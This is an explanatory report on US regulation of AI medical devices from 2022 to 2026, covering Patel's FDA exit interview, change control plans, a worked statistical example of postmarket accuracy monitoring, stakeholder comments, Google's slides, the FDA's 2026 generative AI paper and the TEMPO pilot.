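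## 2022 to 2026: monitoring AI in use, and who can require it

The figures on a device's label come from tests that the maker ran before selling it. To know whether they still hold a year later, somebody has to measure the device in use. When Patel left the FDA in 2022, he said the agency needed new powers from Congress to oversee devices this way.

### Patel's exit interview

Patel announced his departure on April 30, 2022, after more than 13 years at the agency. He had become its chief digital health officer for global strategy and innovation only that February. Eight days after the announcement, he gave an interview to the trade journalist Al-Faruque, published as *Outgoing CDRH digital health chief* (2022).

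Patel said the FDA had known from the start that it could not do Pre-Cert, its program for certifying software companies, "within our current authorities". He now agreed with the lawyer Brad Thompson, an early critic, that a permanent version of the program would require a change in the law.

Patel said continuous oversight "will take additional congressional authorities". In his view, the FDA needed the power to use evidence from a digital product's real-world use when deciding whether to authorize it, and to make companies report what they learned from that evidence. He also wanted the agency to be able to rely on a company's own appraisal when deciding whether a product could go on sale. Other powers would have to evolve too. For example, the FDA would need to decide which changes to an algorithm were significant.

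Relying on company appraisals would weaken the check on devices before sale, while mandatory reports would add a check once they were in use. If Congress had allowed the appraisals without requiring the reports, patients could have been less protected than before.

Patel also called the lack of high-quality data one of the biggest hurdles for digital health products. He advised companies to start by "knowing what you have and what it represents", and then to expand their data. He said those that cared about equity and access should "go seek that data out".

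He told Al-Faruque that he felt "the mission was accomplished", referring to the policies and programs the FDA had built. But the agency still lacked the powers he had just listed.

### What Congress and the FDA provided

The FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot that September with a report concluding that the program was impractical under its current powers, according to MedTech Dive. The agency said Congress would need to change the law. But FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* pointed out that the agency described the framework it wanted only as flexible and based on risk.

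Later in 2022, Congress authorized predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), an idea from the FDA's 2019 paper. The agency had already accepted the first ones in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law requires a device to remain safe and effective after a planned change. The plan must include performance requirements for such changes and may require the maker to notify users. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

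A change control plan permits a maker to update a device, so a maker that plans no updates does not need one. Suppose a hospital replaces its bedside monitors and its intensive care alarm starts missing unstable patients. The alarm's algorithm has not changed, so the maker has no planned update to test. All device makers must report certain adverse events and follow the FDA's quality rules, but neither the 2022 provision nor the guidance created a general duty to measure accuracy after sale.

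The same 2022 law is stricter about cybersecurity. It requires makers of internet-connected devices to submit a plan to monitor and fix security weaknesses after sale. Congress could have required a similar plan for diagnostic accuracy.

In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA tell Congress what legal changes it needed to oversee AI devices. Congress later gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of its 2026 funding to report on its powers over how these devices perform after deployment. Patel had named several of the missing powers four years earlier.

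Some people think existing law is enough. It already lets the FDA exempt types of moderate-risk device from premarket review, and the Congressional Research Service notes that an exemption had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology device. Such an exemption would make monitoring more important but would not require anyone to do it.

### How monitoring works

Monitoring starts with a measure, such as sensitivity, and a source of confirmed diagnoses to compare with the device's results. The maker or hospital then sets a threshold for concern and decides in advance what to do if performance crosses it.

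Take the invented eye-disease software from the sample label, which flags 90 of every 100 people with the disease. A clinic uses it on 200 patients a month, of whom ten have the disease. The clinic wants to know if sensitivity falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The usual approximation gives the number of confirmed cases it needs:

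n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. At ten cases a month, the clinic needs about seven months. For a group that makes up a tenth of cases, it needs almost six years, by which time it will probably have replaced the software.

Among 69 people with the disease, the software should miss about seven if its sensitivity is still 90%, and about 14 if it has fallen to 80%. If the clinic investigated once it counted 12 misses, it would raise a false alarm about 4% of the time and detect the fall 75% of the time. Acting at 11 misses would raise the false alarm rate to 8% and the detection rate to 84%. Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. A maker that runs 12 separate checks a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least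 one.

If the count reaches the threshold, the clinic and the maker have to find the cause. If the misses come from one camera, the clinic could stop using the software with it. If they come from a faulty update, the maker could restore the previous version and warn other clinics. If the patients have changed, retraining may help, and a suitable change control plan would let the maker release the retrained version quickly.

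### Pooled data, cost and late diagnoses

Clinics can get an answer much sooner by combining their results. The table shows how long it takes to collect 69 confirmed cases if 20 similar clinics share their data.

| Patients monitored | Confirmed cases a month | Time to reach 69 |
|---|---|---|
| One clinic, everyone | 10 | 7 months |
| One clinic, a group with a tenth of cases | 1 | 5 years 9 months |
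| 20 clinics, everyone | 200 | 10 days |
| 20 clinics, the same group | 20 | 3½ months |

Fast detection matters most if a fault affects every clinic. When the software's sensitivity falls to 80%, it misses about seven extra people in every 69 cases. If 20 clinics monitor separately, the software will miss about 140 extra people by the time each clinic has its 69 cases. If the clinics pool their data, they need only 69 cases between them, and the total would be about seven.

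Pooling can also hide a local failure. If sensitivity drops to 50% at one of the 20 clinics and stays at 90% elsewhere, the combined figure is still 88%. The AI would miss about five cases in ten at the affected clinic instead of one, so that clinic needs its own results as well.

Confirming the diagnoses is expensive. Only one in 20 of the clinic's patients has the disease, so a specialist would have to examine about 1,380 people to find 69 cases. The clinic presumably bought the software to avoid sending everyone to a specialist. The clinic could refer only a random tenth of the patients the software classified as healthy, but over seven months that sample would contain about one missed case whether the software's sensitivity was 90% or 80%.

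Counting how many people the software flags is cheaper, but the clinic learns little from it about missed disease. With the false alarm rate on the sample label, the software flags 28 of 200 patients a month when sensitivity is 90% and 27 when it is 80%, a difference nobody would notice. A sudden jump to 50 would be obvious, so the clinic can still use the count to detect a broken camera or a bad update.

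Some diagnoses also take a long time to confirm. Intensive care staff may know within hours whether a patient became unstable, but a cancer that software missed on a scan might not be found for a year. If every diagnosis took a year to confirm, the seven months in the example would become 19.

### Who should do the work

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It asked about performance measures, data sources, triggers for reassessing a device and how people work with AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency acknowledged that existing methods give a baseline but cannot predict how a device will perform in changing conditions, as Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025) reported.

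More than 100 comments arrived, and MedTech Dive found a clear split among them. AdvaMed, an association of device makers, wanted the FDA to use its existing quality rules and warned against duplicating them. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that algorithms that keep learning might need monitoring after sale, but locked ones might not. However, even a locked algorithm may give worse results when a clinic buys a new camera.

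The American Hospital Association said that manufacturers should be required to monitor their AI tools, and that some hospitals, especially rural ones, might lack the staff to do it. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring. Radiologists were more willing to take part. The American College of Radiology (ACR) stressed testing at the hospital before use and continuous monitoring afterward.

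Manufacturers can combine results from many hospitals and fix the software, but the hospitals have the diagnoses. Requiring only manufacturers to monitor AI would therefore not be enough if hospitals could not collect or share the data. Small hospitals are the most likely to need help, and monitoring that excluded them would miss their patients.

The hospital association also asked the FDA to add risks specific to AI to its adverse event reports. Such reports can warn of unusual failures, but they are a poor way to measure sensitivity. If the software misses a person's eye disease and their sight worsens a year later, the doctor may not connect this with the software's normal result, and then nobody will file a report. Even if every miss were reported, the FDA could not calculate sensitivity without knowing how many people with the disease the software had checked.

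Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, raised harms that seldom appear in such reports, including extra appointments, delays and distress. Other patients asked for notice when a model changes and for testing across diverse populations.

### Patel's slides at Google

Patel left the US Food and Drug Administration for Google in 2022. In May 2026 Google Health listed him as senior director for global digital health strategy and regulatory affairs. Google sells AI models that others use to build health products, so it has a commercial interest in how regulators divide responsibility between model developers and product makers.

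The clearest evidence of Patel's work on this subject at Google is *Approaches for AI/GenAI in Healthcare* (Patel, 2025), a set of slides for a Japanese audience. The slides carry his name and job title but also describe Google's approach and products, so they may represent the company's position more than his personal views.

Under "common themes observed", the slides list high-quality, diverse and unbiased data, transparency, and continuous monitoring after deployment. Patel had promoted all of these at the FDA, but the heading indicates that the list summarizes what governments and other groups want. The "call to action" near the end includes no request for compulsory monitoring or for reports to regulators, although Patel had said in 2022 that the FDA needed the power to require such reports.

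The call to action is for governments to "regulate real-world effects, not scientific progress". The slides do not make clear how to read this. It could fit Patel's earlier case for oversight after sale, since a missed diagnosis is a real-world effect. It could also support waiting for harm before acting, which would conflict with his 2020 warning about discovering a missing patient group only once a product was on the market.

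Google also wanted transparency rules to be "balanced and feasible", and asked governments to avoid burdening research and development. In 2021 Patel had wanted to learn what transparency meant to users before deciding how to achieve it, while the emphasis in 2025 was more on what companies could manage. The slides do promote model cards for Google's open models, which would give a hospital some of the information doctors requested in 2021.

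One slide divides the work between general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini, and the health applications built on them. The model's overall performance would be tracked on benchmarks such as MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The slide lists monitoring for "drift in the real world", meaning a change in performance over time, under the application.

This is reasonable because the same model may summarize records in one hospital and advice for patients in another, and only the application's maker knows what counts as an error in each. It also suits Google, whose customers would bear much of the cost. And an application's maker may struggle to explain a drop in performance if the supplier has changed the model without notice.

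### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

The FDA took up that problem on August 18, 2026, in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. As of June, the agency did not appear to have authorized any generative AI devices, though it had authorized about 1,450 other AI devices.

A chatbot can receive almost any question and answer it in many ways, whereas a conventional device might give one of two answers about a photograph. The FDA said the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for its traditional approach to testing (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency suggested testing a device somewhat as medical boards test doctors. The maker would first run benchmark tests of knowledge and safety, then confirm performance in clinical conditions, perhaps by running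 the device on real cases without letting it affect care.

The amount of evidence could depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm an error would cause. A tool that estimates the risk of heart disease would rank as less independent than one that prescribes drugs by itself.

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three ways a maker could monitor a device after sale: repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift in the patients, data or underlying model. Each would catch different faults. Repeating a benchmark can quickly show whether a model update has made the device worse, but the test questions stay the same when the patients change. Clinicians can recognize dangerous advice in a conversation, but they may not know that the patient had an undiagnosed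 disease, so the maker also needs confirmed diagnoses.

The FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than the general-purpose model inside it, much as in Google's slides. But it asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in another company's model, for example through contracts or technical controls. Under another proposal, model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device makers to cite in their applications. If Google filed nothing and changed its model often, a small device maker would have little to rely on beyond its contract and its own tests.

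The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. Pre-Cert rested on a similar exchange and raised the same legal question of whether the agency would need new powers. The FDA expressly left that question open in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thought the monitoring ideas might require new powers, while the ideas for premarket testing seemed to fit existing processes. If so, the FDA could relax its premarket demands sooner than it could enforce the monitoring meant to make up for it. Lenz also noted that, in practice, the agency had been reluctant to accept postmarket evidence in place of premarket evidence.

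Patients, healthcare providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, wanted manufacturers to be accountable for their devices and to use change control plans. It also called for joint federal and state "sandboxes", or supervised trials under adjusted rules (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Covington expected formal policy to take months or years.

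### Devices in use before authorization

The FDA was already trying a version of this exchange on a small scale. In January 2026 it began taking applications for a pilot called TEMPO, linked to a Medicare program that pays for the care of chronic conditions. A selected company can offer its device within that program before the FDA authorizes it for that use, because the agency agrees not to enforce certain legal requirements, which can include premarket authorization.

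The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* requires that the device not pose a potentially serious risk and that patients use it as part of outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision. The FDA asks for evidence that the device is adequately safe and might reasonably help, along with performance goals, a plan for monitoring real-world results, and interim reports, perhaps every six months. It expects companies to use the results in a later application for authorization. Patients must give enhanced consent, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*.

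Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, became the first participant in the FDA's TEMPO pilot in July 2026. Three more companies had joined by August 21, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. Cadence offers software that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs, SonderMind has an app for depression and anxiety, and Limbic is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioral therapy. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* that it has not yet evaluated how effective the devices are for the uses in the pilot.

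TEMPO comes close to what Patel wanted in 2022, because participating companies must report what they learn and the FDA can use that evidence in its decision. But participation is voluntary, and the FDA plans to accept only about 40 companies. Makers of AI devices already on sale have no new duties under the pilot.

The conditions it covers are also easier to monitor than many diagnoses. A blood pressure cuff gives an immediate result that no specialist needs to confirm. The result can still be hard to interpret, because people often start treatment when their blood pressure is unusually high, and some would have improved without the software. A company would need a comparison group to tell how much of the improvement came from the software. The FDA's list of suggested information includes a statistical plan but does not specify a comparison group or results broken down by age, sex or race.
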